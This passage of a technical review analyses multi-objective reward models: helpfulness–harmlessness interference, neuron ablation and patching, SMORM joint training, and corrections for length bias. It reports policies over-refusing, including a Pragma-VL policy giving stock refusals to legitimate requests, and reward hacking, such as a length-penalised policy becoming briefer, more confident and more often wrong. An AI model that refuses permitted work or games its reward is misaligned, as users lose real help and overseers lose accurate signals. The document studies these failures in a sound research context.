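| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model scores about 6 points below the average of the two specialists at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The gap does not shrink with size in the GPT-2 family. The SmolLM2 trend fits Anthropic's earlier finding that larger reward models lose less from mixed data.

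Tanwar and Atanasova then tested the models on 25 tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style. They counted 17 of these as helpfulness tasks and 8 as harmlessness tasks. Each of the five tasks below is a choice between two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
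| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| LLMBar, adversarial "neighbor" pairs | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

The specialists seem to have learned nearly unconditional rules. The helpful model almost always scores an answer above a refusal, and the harmless model does the opposite. XSTest mixes dangerous prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words, so a reward model has to tell them apart to do well. Averaged over the test's two halves, the helpful model scores 51%, the harmless model 52% and the mixed model 75%. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasize that the mixed model often does worse than the better specialist on a task, but on XSTest, which requires both objectives, it does much better than either.

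Each adversarial pair in LLMBar contains a plain, correct response and one that looks helpful but doesn't follow the instruction. The harmless model does well on these pairs, and Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to misleading answers. I doubt this, because the same model picks the weaker answer in 82% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs. It may give lower scores to whatever looks more helpful, which is right on LLMBar but wrong on AlpacaEval.

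### What behavioral retention measures

To quantify what joint training loses, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioral retention. If $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models get right, then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS}\cap(C_H\cup C_S)|}{|C_H\cup C_S|}$$

Suppose the helpful model gets items 1 to 6 right, the harmless model items 5 to 10, and the mixed model items 1 to 5. Between them, the two specialists get all ten items right. The mixed model gets five of those right, so retention is 0.5.

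Average retention was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. Retention ranged from 0.958 on the harder AlpacaEval pairs to 0.238 on LLMBar's "neighbor" pairs. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves coarse behaviors, such as refusing offensive requests, better than subtle ones. In SmolLM2, average retention on the harmlessness tasks rose with model size, from 0.53 to 0.65 to 0.73.

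These numbers overstate how much the mixed model has forgotten. Retention counts every item a specialist gets right, including those it gets right by luck or by always preferring a refusal. If three unrelated models guessed on pairs of responses, the third would "retain" half of what the first two got right. With four responses to choose from, as in most of RewardBench 2, it would retain a quarter. Retention on that benchmark's focus task is 0.249, about what guessing would give. When the specialists follow opposite rules, one of them is right on almost every item, so retention is close to the mixed model's accuracy. On XSTest prompts that should be refused, retention is 0.864 and accuracy is 86.1%.

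The mixed models' scores also lie closer to zero, even on pairs they rank correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as poorer calibration, but smaller gaps between scores may be appropriate for a less accurate model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.85 corresponds to 70% confidence that the higher-scoring response is better, and a gap of 0.58 to 64%.

### Switching off the most active neurons

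To look for the conflict inside the networks, Tanwar and Atanasova averaged the activity of each MLP neuron in every layer over the comparisons for one objective and kept the top 10%. Most of these were in the late layers. They then set these neurons' activity to zero and ran the tests again.

In the harmless model, this lowered accuracy by about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and raised it slightly on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful model, it lowered accuracy by about 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised it by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote their own objective and often suppress the other.

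The gains on the opposing side have a simpler explanation. The helpful model starts far below chance on most harmlessness tasks, so almost any damage to it would raise its accuracy there:

| Task | Helpful model, before and after | Harmless model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.2 → 14.1 | 95.8 → 71.9 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 → 27.5 | 98.7 → 71.2 |
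| XSTest, should answer | 91.4 → 70.1 | 5.8 → 32.8 |

All of these scores moved toward 50%, the level of guessing, as did nearly all the other harmlessness scores of the two specialists. The neurons clearly affect each model's preference for answers or refusals. But a model with a weaker preference for either makes fewer systematic mistakes, whether or not any neuron suppresses the other objective.

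Selecting the most active neurons also favors large effects. A neuron that is very active on helpfulness data may be just as active on a weather report, because it does something every text requires. Setting it to zero removes a large, constant part of the network's computation. Tanwar and Atanasova compared the most active neurons with random ones and with those whose activity had changed most from the base model. The most active neurons had the largest effect, but this would be expected even if they had no specific role in helpfulness or harmlessness.

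Replacing a neuron's activity with its average value is a gentler test than setting it to zero because it keeps the part that is constant across inputs. Under this mean ablation, five of the six harmless models stayed within about 7 points of their original accuracy on harmlessness comparisons, some above it and some below. The sixth fell from 72% to 22%. Zero ablation reduced all six to between 49% and 68%. Tanwar and Atanasova reasonably preferred zero ablation because the results of mean ablation varied widely. Still, the difference between the two methods suggests that part of the accuracy loss under zero ablation came from removing activity the network needs on any input.

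### Neurons that both objectives share

Of the neurons on either the helpful or the harmless model's list of top neurons, about 50% are on both lists. For random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer, the overlap is 30%.

Chance overlap is this high because the selected neurons are concentrated in a few layers. If the top 10% of all neurons lay in a fifth of the layers, each list would contain half of the neurons in those layers. Two random lists would then share a quarter of the neurons in those layers and together cover three quarters, so their overlap would be one third.

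The overlap exceeds 30%, so the two models share more active neurons than their layers alone would predict. But both models started from the same pretrained network, and neurons that were already active in it could explain the excess. A stricter control would compare each list with the neurons most active in the original language model on unrelated text.

Tanwar and Atanasova next switched off groups of these neurons in the mixed model. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points.

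| Neurons switched off | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Only on the harmless model's list | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Only on the helpful model's list | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons matter far more to the mixed model than the other neurons do. This could be because they serve both objectives, but they could also serve language in general, since a neuron on both lists is likely to be among the most active of all.

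Activation patching distinguishes these possibilities better. Tanwar and Atanasova replaced the shared neurons' activity in the mixed model with their activity in the helpful model and, separately, in the harmless model. They scored the result +1 if both replacements changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. If the neurons carried common features, the score should be positive.

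| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random control for shared | +0.375 | +0.088 |
| Unique to each specialist | +0.375 | +0.029 |
| Random control for unique | 0.000 | +0.019 |

On the harmlessness tasks, the two patches worked in opposite directions about three times as often as in the same direction. With random neurons, they usually worked in the same direction, perhaps because inserting activity from another model disrupts the network in similar ways. This contrast is the study's best evidence for a conflict at the level of neurons.

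On the helpfulness tasks, the score of −0.039 is close to an even split, and the random control is only slightly higher. Any conflict therefore appears mainly when the choice is between answering and refusing. The score also doesn't reflect the size of each effect, so a change of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 20. The eight harmlessness tasks are closely related, so their results aren't independent.

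This result also doesn't show that competition over shared neurons causes the mixed model's lower accuracy, because the patched activity comes from specialists that never had to serve both objectives. In the mixed model, a shared neuron could serve both by being highly active on dangerous prompts and quiet on ordinary ones. Comparing model sizes would help test the claim. If the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 shows as much opposition between the patches as the 135-million-parameter one, while losing only 1 point of accuracy instead of 6, the opposition can't be what determines how much accuracy is lost.

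### A similar result in 7B policies

Tanwar and Atanasova's approach builds on *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied policies instead of reward models. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on HH-RLHF's harmlessness or helpfulness comparisons. The training rescaled neurons' activity without changing the underlying weights, so each neuron kept its meaning and patching between versions was easier to interpret.

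One study selected neurons by how much training had changed their activity, which avoids picking neurons that are active on any text. Patching in about 5% of neurons from a safety-trained version restored 90% of that version's safety, while patching in random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The neurons that changed most in safety training also tended to change most in helpfulness training, and this overlap was much larger than the overlap with reasoning training.

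Chen and colleagues then patched about 15,000 shared neurons between the two versions of each policy. Two reward models, one for harm and one for helpfulness, scored the responses to prompts from a safety dataset.

| Policy | Safe version with helpful activity: harm | Same: helpfulness | Helpful version with safe activity: harm | Same: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
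| Mistral 7B | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

Each patch made one quality better and the other worse, as in the small reward models. This result addresses some objections to Tanwar and Atanasova's study, because these networks are larger, the selection is more specific and the random control is stronger. But the training data again came from HH-RLHF, and the prompts were again ones where an answer can do harm.

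The trade-off is also uneven. In Mistral, patching the safe version's activity into the helpful version lowered its harm score by 11.9 and its helpfulness by 1.1 points, while the reverse patch raised helpfulness by 7.3. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two objectives require different activity in the same neurons. Their experiment shows that neither version's activity is best for both objectives, but a third pattern, learned from both together, could still do well on both.

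### SMORM: two kinds of head on one network

Zhang, Liu and colleagues call their design the Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model, or SMORM. A single network produces the hidden state $h$. One head, $w_S$, learns overall preference from comparisons, and a set of attribute heads, $W_M$, learns from ratings $\mathbf{r}$ such as those for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S\cdot(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_M^\top h-\mathbf{r}\big\|^2$$

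The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second is ordinary regression. Both terms train the shared network, whereas ArmoRM's backbone stayed frozen. The comparisons and ratings may come from different prompts and responses. After training, users can take the score from the preference head, the average of the attribute heads, or the average of those two scores.

Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of head alone and then jointly. The comparisons came from Unified-Feedback. The ratings came from UltraFeedback in the larger setting and HelpSteer2 in the smaller one. The table gives average RewardBench scores.

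| Network and number of comparisons | Preference head alone | Same head, joint | Attribute heads alone | Same heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training helped both kinds of head every time, by up to 13.9 points. Part of the gain must come from extra data, because the joint models learned from both datasets and each separate model from only one. A smaller experiment with Llama 3.2 3B removed most of this data advantage by deriving the comparisons from the same UltraFeedback ratings. Joint training still improved the preference head from 52.9 to 56.4 and the attribute heads from 50.0 to 56.3. All of these smaller models perform close to chance, so the experiment supports the claim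 that joint training helps but doesn't show how much it would help a good reward model.

The averages also hide some losses. On RewardBench's harder chat prompts, the score from the attribute heads of the Mistral model trained on 400,000 comparisons fell from 65.1 to 61.0.

### What SMORM's theorems guarantee

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the preference head alone can give a policy the benefits of all the attributes. If $r_S$ is its score and $r_M$ the average of the $K$ attribute scores, then for every response

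$$r_M \;\ge\; c\,r_S - \varepsilon$$

The constant $c$ measures how strongly the attributes rise with overall preference, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything that relation misses. The theorem assumes that hidden states have limited length and vary in every direction. It also assumes that the attributes' covariances with overall preference sum to at least zero. Zhang and colleagues consider this natural because responses that people prefer usually have higher ratings overall.

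A lower bound on an average protects no single attribute. The proof splits each attribute score into a multiple $\beta_i$ of the preference score and a remainder, and $c$ is the average of the $\beta_i$. Suppose there are two attributes, with $\beta = 1.5$ for helpfulness and $\beta = -0.5$ for safety, and ignore the remainders:

| Preference score | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Lower bound, $c = 0.5$ |
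|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The assumption holds because $1.5 - 0.5$ is positive, and the average equals the bound. But a policy that raises the preference score makes its responses steadily less safe. The same could happen to any attribute that falls as overall preference rises, provided the other attributes outweigh it.

The bound may also be too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues point out that a response with a higher preference score has a higher lower bound but can still have a lower attribute average. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, responses with preference scores of 2 and 1 have lower bounds of 0 and −0.5, but their attribute averages could be 0.1 and 0.9. The formula for $\varepsilon$ divides by the square root of the smallest variance of the preference differences in any direction. In a real network, most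 directions hardly vary, so $\varepsilon$ could be very large. Zhang and colleagues don't report its value.

The theorem also doesn't explain why joint training helps. The proof treats the hidden states as fixed, so it also applies to two heads fitted separately on a frozen network that meets the assumptions. The value of $c$ depends on the hidden states and the ratings, which exist whether or not anyone trains the attribute heads, so leaving those heads untrained does not make $c$ fall to zero, as Zhang and colleagues argue it does.

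In a second theorem, Zhang and colleagues conclude that, with enough data, training both heads together gives each a lower expected squared error than training it alone. Both kinds of label carry information about the same network parameters, so using both makes the parameter estimates less variable.

This argument assumes that one set of network weights can fit both kinds of label without systematic error. If the network is too small to fit both objectives, training on the extra labels can produce a compromise that is wrong for both. This could explain why the smallest mixed models of Tanwar and Atanasova lost accuracy.

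The second proof also relies less on positive correlation than Zhang and colleagues suggest. An attribute's information about the preference head enters the proof as a square, so a negative correlation with preference adds as much as a positive one of the same size. The attribute only needs its own head, whose weights can have the opposite sign.

### Policies trained with SMORM

To test for reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues used each reward model to train a policy and to pick the best of up to 405 responses. Their "gold" measure of real quality was a separate 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They set the drift penalty to zero during policy training, which makes hacking more likely than in ordinary practice.

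In the harder setting, the reward models learned from one set of comparisons and the policy received prompts from another. The table shows how the gold score changed as optimization increased, for reward models based on Gemma 2B.

| Reward model | Policy training | Best of n |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, which also learns to generate text | rose | fell |
| ODIN, which has a separate head for length | fell | rose modestly |
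| Separate preference and attribute models, averaged | rose steadily | worse than a plain preference model |
| SMORM, preference head alone | rose most, with the next row | rose most, with the next row |
| SMORM, both kinds of head | rose most, with the previous row | rose most, with the previous row |

Averaging two separate models helped in policy training, but the weak attribute model made the average less effective in best-of-n selection. SMORM's preference head did about as well alone as with the attribute heads, so the benefit seems to come from the ratings' effect on the shared network rather than from adding attribute scores to the reward.

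With reward models based on Mistral 7B, neither the plain preference model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking in this setting. SMORM still produced a better policy, with higher gold scores, so its advantage there did not come from preventing a collapse.

GPT-4o also compared the policies' responses to 500 prompts. With the smaller training set, it preferred the SMORM policy's response in 75.7% of cases and the response of the policy trained with a plain preference model in 23.8%. With the larger set, the figures were 71.3% and 28.0%. Against the GRM policy, the SMORM policy won 69.5% of comparisons with the smaller set and 65.7% with the larger one.

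Zhang and colleagues also used SMORM's attribute heads to track each attribute during policy training. When the plain preference model supplied the reward, responses became more complex and verbose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When SMORM's preference head supplied it, all five scores rose. The comparison illustrates how a rising single score can hide losses on particular attributes, but it is weaker evidence that SMORM prevents them, because the attribute heads share a network with the preference head that trained the second policy. A flaw in that network could raise the reward and all five attribute scores together. Human ratings of the same responses would be an independent check.

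### A 7B model against a 70B model

Zhang and colleagues report that a 7B SMORM outperforms Nvidia's 70B reward model, which was trained on the same HelpSteer2 ratings, by 89.0 to 88.8 on RewardBench. The 70B model scores higher on safety (92.8 to 91.6) and reasoning (90.7 to 89.0), while the 7B model's advantage comes from chat.

A 0.2-point lead is effectively a tie, but tying a model ten times larger is still a good result. Much of that result comes from a learned gate like ArmoRM's. A 7B SMORM trained on the same data scores 79.9 with the plain average of its attribute heads. The 7B model was also trained on 40,000 comparisons that the 70B model didn't have, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of joint training.

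An 8B version built from Llama 3.1 ties with ArmoRM at 90.4, though it used only 20,000 rated examples and ArmoRM used about 585,000. Its comparisons came from Skywork's 80,000-pair dataset. Skywork's own 8B model, which has an ordinary single head, scores 93.1 in the same paper, so the attribute heads worked well with few ratings but didn't beat a strong single-score model.

### Why both results can hold

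Tanwar and Atanasova combined labels that often favor opposite kinds of response. On ordinary requests, the helpfulness comparisons favor the fuller answer, while the harmlessness comparisons often favor saying less. Zhang and colleagues combined labels that mostly agree, since no attribute in HelpSteer2 correlates negatively with helpfulness. In the Llama 3.2 3B experiment, they computed the preferences from the ratings. When the labels agree this much, nearly every head can use the same feature, roughly "better response".

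A toy model shows why opposed labels are harder to learn. Let $e = 1$ for an answer and $e = -1$ for a refusal, and let $d = 1$ for a dangerous prompt and $d = 0$ for an ordinary one. The helpful specialist can use the score $e$ and the harmless specialist $-e$. A mixed model has to compute

$$r = e\,(1-2d)$$

which favors answers on ordinary prompts and refusals on dangerous ones. No fixed weight on $e$ can do this, so the earlier layers have to recognize danger and combine it with what the response does. A small network may manage this poorly, even though the labels don't contradict each other.

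Larger networks seem better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured how far a prompt's hidden state lay from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. In a 52-billion-parameter model, this distance ranked a hostile prompt as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time, and about 94% of the time after the researchers added ten hostile examples. Smaller models did worse, which fits the shrinking gap in SmolLM2.

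The studies also differ in the number of heads. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models have one head, so a single score has to fit opposed labels. With separate heads, one can use $e$ and the other $-e$, and the conflict only has to be resolved in the rule that combines the scores.

*Pragma-VL* (2026) compares reward model designs for safety and helpfulness in a 7B model that also processes images. The policy trained with a single-head reward model performed far worse than before training, because it learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. A reward model that first learned separate scores and then learned to combine them brought marginal gains, and one with parallel heads did better. The designs also differed in their training procedures, so the number of heads may not be the only cause of these differences.

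### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would be to train reward models on pairs labeled for both helpfulness and harmlessness, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, and vary only the share of pairs on which the two labels disagree. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) computes this share before training, along with the correlation between the two scores on a model's own responses. At each level of disagreement, researchers would use the same pairs to train a single-head model, a model with two heads on a shared network, and two separate models, each in several sizes.

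The analysis would have to allow for a loss that no network can avoid. If the labels disagree on a share $q$ of pairs, a single score can satisfy only one of the two labels on each of those pairs. Its average accuracy over both objectives therefore can't exceed

$$1-\frac{q}{2}$$

If two objectives disagree on 40% of pairs, a single score can reach an average accuracy of at most 80% across them, regardless of how the model's neurons behave. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so this limit doesn't explain the lower accuracy of Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models. The two-head model has no such limit, so if it were less accurate than separate models, that would be a sign of interference in the shared network.

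If opposed labels explain the difference between the studies, joint training should help when the labels mostly agree, and only the single-head model should get much worse as disagreement rises. If the objectives compete for neurons, the two-head model should get worse too, especially in small networks, and patching its shared neurons should have more opposed effects on the two objectives as its accuracy falls.

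The experiment should also include unrelated objectives. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that pairs of reward models for dialogue systematically ranked responses in opposite orders, while pairs for summarization agreed about half the time, as unrelated scores would. The positive correlation in SMORM's data is a stronger condition than the absence of conflict, because objectives that rarely conflict don't necessarily support each other.

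The closest existing experiment trained policies rather than reward models. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) varied the share of conflicting pairs in the data for direct preference optimization, then combined the resulting policies. As the share rose, results fell on all objectives, and at 90% the policies were barely better than the model before preference training. A stronger starting model did better overall, but conflict lowered its results too.

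The conflicting pairs may be worth keeping. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) compares a method that selects informative pairs with a version that excludes conflicts, and concludes that conflicts can provide useful supervision. Conflicting pairs made up 50% to 60% of those the method selected from PKU-SafeRLHF, but their share of the whole dataset may be lower because the method favors pairs that the policy gets wrong on some objective. Only conflicting pairs directly show a reward model how a more helpful response can be less safe, which is a reason to keep them in the proposed experiment and give each label its own head.

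## Separating verbosity from quality

Developers usually want a reward model to score helpfulness, correctness and safety without favoring length for its own sake. Many have tried to remove verbosity from the other scores by subtracting it, giving it a separate head, or deleting a direction from the hidden state. These methods change the angles between heads or the correlations between their scores, so the correction can produce a measured conflict between helpfulness and verbosity.

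### How ArmoRM subtracts verbosity

Before its gate combines the scores, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}$$

Wang and colleagues chose $\lambda_i$ so that $r_i'$ had no correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback.

For ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the multiple has a simple formula. A correlation is zero when the covariance is zero, so we need

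$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verb}},\, r_{\text{verb}}) = \operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verb}}) - \lambda_i \operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{verb}}) = 0$$

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verb}})}{\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{verb}})}$$

This is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts $r_i$ from verbosity. The corrected score is the residual from this line, plus a constant. A response gets a high corrected helpfulness score if it is more helpful than other responses of the same verbosity.

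Wang and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and has no such formula for $\lambda_i$. A numerical search still works, because raising $\lambda_i$ can only move wordier responses down relative to terser ones, so the rank correlation never increases.

### How the subtraction creates an opposed direction

Suppose the verbosity head is $(1,0)$, the helpfulness head is $(0,1)$, and the two hidden coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The heads are at a right angle, but their scores correlate at 0.8. The covariance is 0.8 and the variance 1, so $\lambda = 0.8$ and the corrected helpfulness head is

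$$(0,1) - 0.8\,(1,0) = (-0.8,\, 1)$$

Its covariance with verbosity is $-0.8 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0.8 = 0$, as intended. Its cosine with the verbosity head is

$$\frac{-0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2+1^2}} \approx -0.62$$

Nadaf's software would label this pair "in-conflict", but the subtraction alone produced the negative cosine. An analyst who looked only at the corrected heads might mistake it for evidence that the network represents helpfulness and verbosity as opposites.

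The correction also changes many rankings. A wordy response at $(2, 1.5)$ has a higher original helpfulness score than a terse one at $(0,0)$, but its corrected score is $-0.1$, so it now ranks below the terse one. The table shows how the effects grow with the original correlation, assuming normally distributed differences between responses.

| Correlation before correction | Cosine after correction | Pairs whose helpfulness order changes |
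|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 6% |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | 17% |
| 0.8 | −0.62 | 30% |

### Negative net weights and new data

The same rule applied to the verbosity score itself gives a multiple of 1, which removes that score entirely. The total then contains verbosity only with the net weight

$$-\sum_{i \ne \text{verb}} g_i\,\lambda_i$$

Suppose helpfulness has $\lambda = 0.8$ and safety has $\lambda = 0.4$. With gate weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the net weight of verbosity is −0.68. Reversing the gate weights changes it to −0.52. The gate therefore changes the verbosity penalty whenever it shifts the balance between the other objectives, even though nobody trained it to set that penalty.

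A multiple that fits one dataset can be wrong for another. If the correlation in the toy example is 0.3 on new data instead of 0.8, the corrected score has a correlation of −0.46 with verbosity, so it favors terse responses. If the correlation is 0.9, the corrected score still rises with verbosity, with a correlation of 0.22. Such shifts are likely, since the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity differs even between the human ratings in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2.

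The gate can reintroduce the correlation with verbosity, even on UltraFeedback. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that ArmoRM corrects each objective before the gate recombines them, so the final score itself isn't decorrelated. For example, corrected helpfulness could rise with verbosity on coding prompts and fall with it on casual ones, with an overall correlation of zero. If the gate gives helpfulness more weight on coding prompts, the final score will tend to rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM only on RewardBench and trained no policy with it, so their results don't show how well the correction works in training.

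### ODIN's separate head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built the separation into reward model training. They put two heads on one network, $w_Q$ for quality and $w_L$ for length, and trained the sum of the two scores with the Bradley-Terry loss. Two extra terms pushed the heads apart:

$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad |w_Q \cdot w_L|$$

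Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a training batch. The first term is smallest when the number of tokens has zero correlation with the quality score and a correlation of 1 with the length score. The second is smallest when the weight vectors are at a right angle. Training could largely minimize both terms by shrinking $w_Q$ to zero, so the researchers added weight normalization, which represents a vector's direction separately from its size. During policy training they dropped the length head and used only the quality score.

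Unlike ArmoRM, ODIN trains the whole network, so it can optimize for both a right angle and zero correlation. On the frozen toy features above, the only direction at a right angle to the verbosity head is helpfulness, which correlates with verbosity at 0.8. ODIN can change the features until quality and length vary separately. The right angle between its heads therefore also results from training, and isn't evidence that people's preferences for quality and length are unrelated.

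The researchers started from Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, and used 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The correlation with length nearly vanished, at little cost in accuracy:

| Measure on held-out comparisons | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall) | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, preferred response longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
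| Accuracy, rejected response longer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The last two rows suggest that ODIN keeps much of the ordinary model's preference for length. Annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs. Together with the accuracies, that share implies that the ordinary model picks the longer response about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%. ODIN still picks the longer response more often than people do, and it is right less than half the time when they preferred the shorter one.

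The likely reason is that the loss computes its correlation over the preferred responses in a batch and, separately, over the rejected ones. The loss therefore mostly compares responses to different prompts, whereas accuracy depends on comparing responses to the same prompt.

ODIN still produced better policies. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with two reinforcement learning methods and had GPT-4 compare their responses to 300 prompts with Vicuna's. They then compared policies with similar average lengths, so that a judge's preference for length couldn't determine the result. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies beat the best policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the search for the ordinary model's policies was larger and included length penalties. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths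 tested.

Later tests are less favorable to ODIN. Bu and colleagues rebuilt it on another dataset, and Lamparth and colleagues report that its policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31%. That test didn't match the policies for length, and ODIN's responses were shorter (206 tokens against 261). In the SMORM experiments, ODIN also failed to prevent reward hacking on new prompts.

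### Curved relations and overcorrection

A score can have no linear correlation with length and still be biased by it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) found that scores rise steeply with length among short responses and then level off, sometimes falling slightly for very long ones. Suppose responses of 0, 100 and 200 words get a bonus of 0, 2 and 2 for length alone. The best-fitting straight line rises by 1 per 100 words, and subtracting that rise leaves 0, 1 and 0. The corrected bonus has no linear correlation with length but still favors responses of 100 words.

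Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, and penalized the reward model when its scores correlated with that prediction. The two networks took turns training, eight steps each. The reward model's accuracy fell on pairs where people preferred the longer response, rose where they preferred the shorter one, and dropped slightly overall. Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop as the loss of a shortcut, since always picking the longer response would get every pair in the first group right. But a model that had lost information about thoroughness would show the same pattern.

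Some newer reward models overcorrect for length bias. *One Bias After Another* took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and used a language model to expand them to about 477 words. Reward models then compared each version with incorrect solutions of about 184 words. An older model picked the correct solution more often when it was expanded. Several recent models, trained on data selected to avoid length bias, picked the incorrect solution more often when the correct one was expanded.

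The researchers' remedy was to compute a length direction from long and short correct solutions, scale it to a unit vector $p$, and delete it from the hidden state. With a linear head, this is the same as changing the head:

$$w\cdot\big(h-(p\cdot h)\,p\big)=\big(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

The new head is at a right angle to $p$, which means their cosine is zero. ArmoRM's rule sets a correlation to zero instead, so the two rules generally produce different heads. Deleting the direction narrowed the gap in both kinds of reward model.

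### Corrections under optimization

A correction for length that works on a fixed set of responses can fail once reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling starts to favor the highest-scoring responses. Chen, Zhu and colleagues noted that the covariance between reward and length can keep changing during reinforcement learning.

Lamparth and colleagues tested two corrections for length bias on five reward models by generating 64 responses to each prompt and picking the highest-scoring one. The first, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it. It cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 over all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, but the correlation grew among responses to the same prompt. The second correction deletes a length direction, as in *One Bias After Another*.

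| Average over five reward models | No correction | Calibration | Direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of within-prompt correlation, general requests | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Size of within-prompt correlation, mathematics | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the selected mathematics answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

After calibration, most of the models scored shorter responses higher on general requests, but all five scored longer ones higher in mathematics. Deleting the direction did better in the comparison, though some of the researchers who ran it had also developed that method.

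Training a policy on a length-corrected score can reverse the original length bias. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic, a network that estimates how good an answer is, as the reward for mathematics problems. The uncorrected score favored short answers, and the policy's answers became 35.2% shorter. With the full length correction, they became 33.6% longer. Two intermediate strengths gave changes of −4.2% and +12.8%. The change in length tracked the strength of the correction almost exactly, but neither shortening nor lengthening the answers came with more correct ones.

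Removing length from the reward can also push the policy toward a different flaw. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Medium penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
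| Open-ended factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The policy became briefer, more confident and more often wrong. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to reward models scoring confident answers higher while a length penalty discourages hedging, so that sounding certain earns the policy more reward. They did not measure whether the reward for confidence drove the change. The 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%. They also capped training responses at 256 tokens, so the experiment can't show how a penalty affects a policy that writes very long answers. The drop in factual accuracy is still a good reason to measure more than length after a correction.

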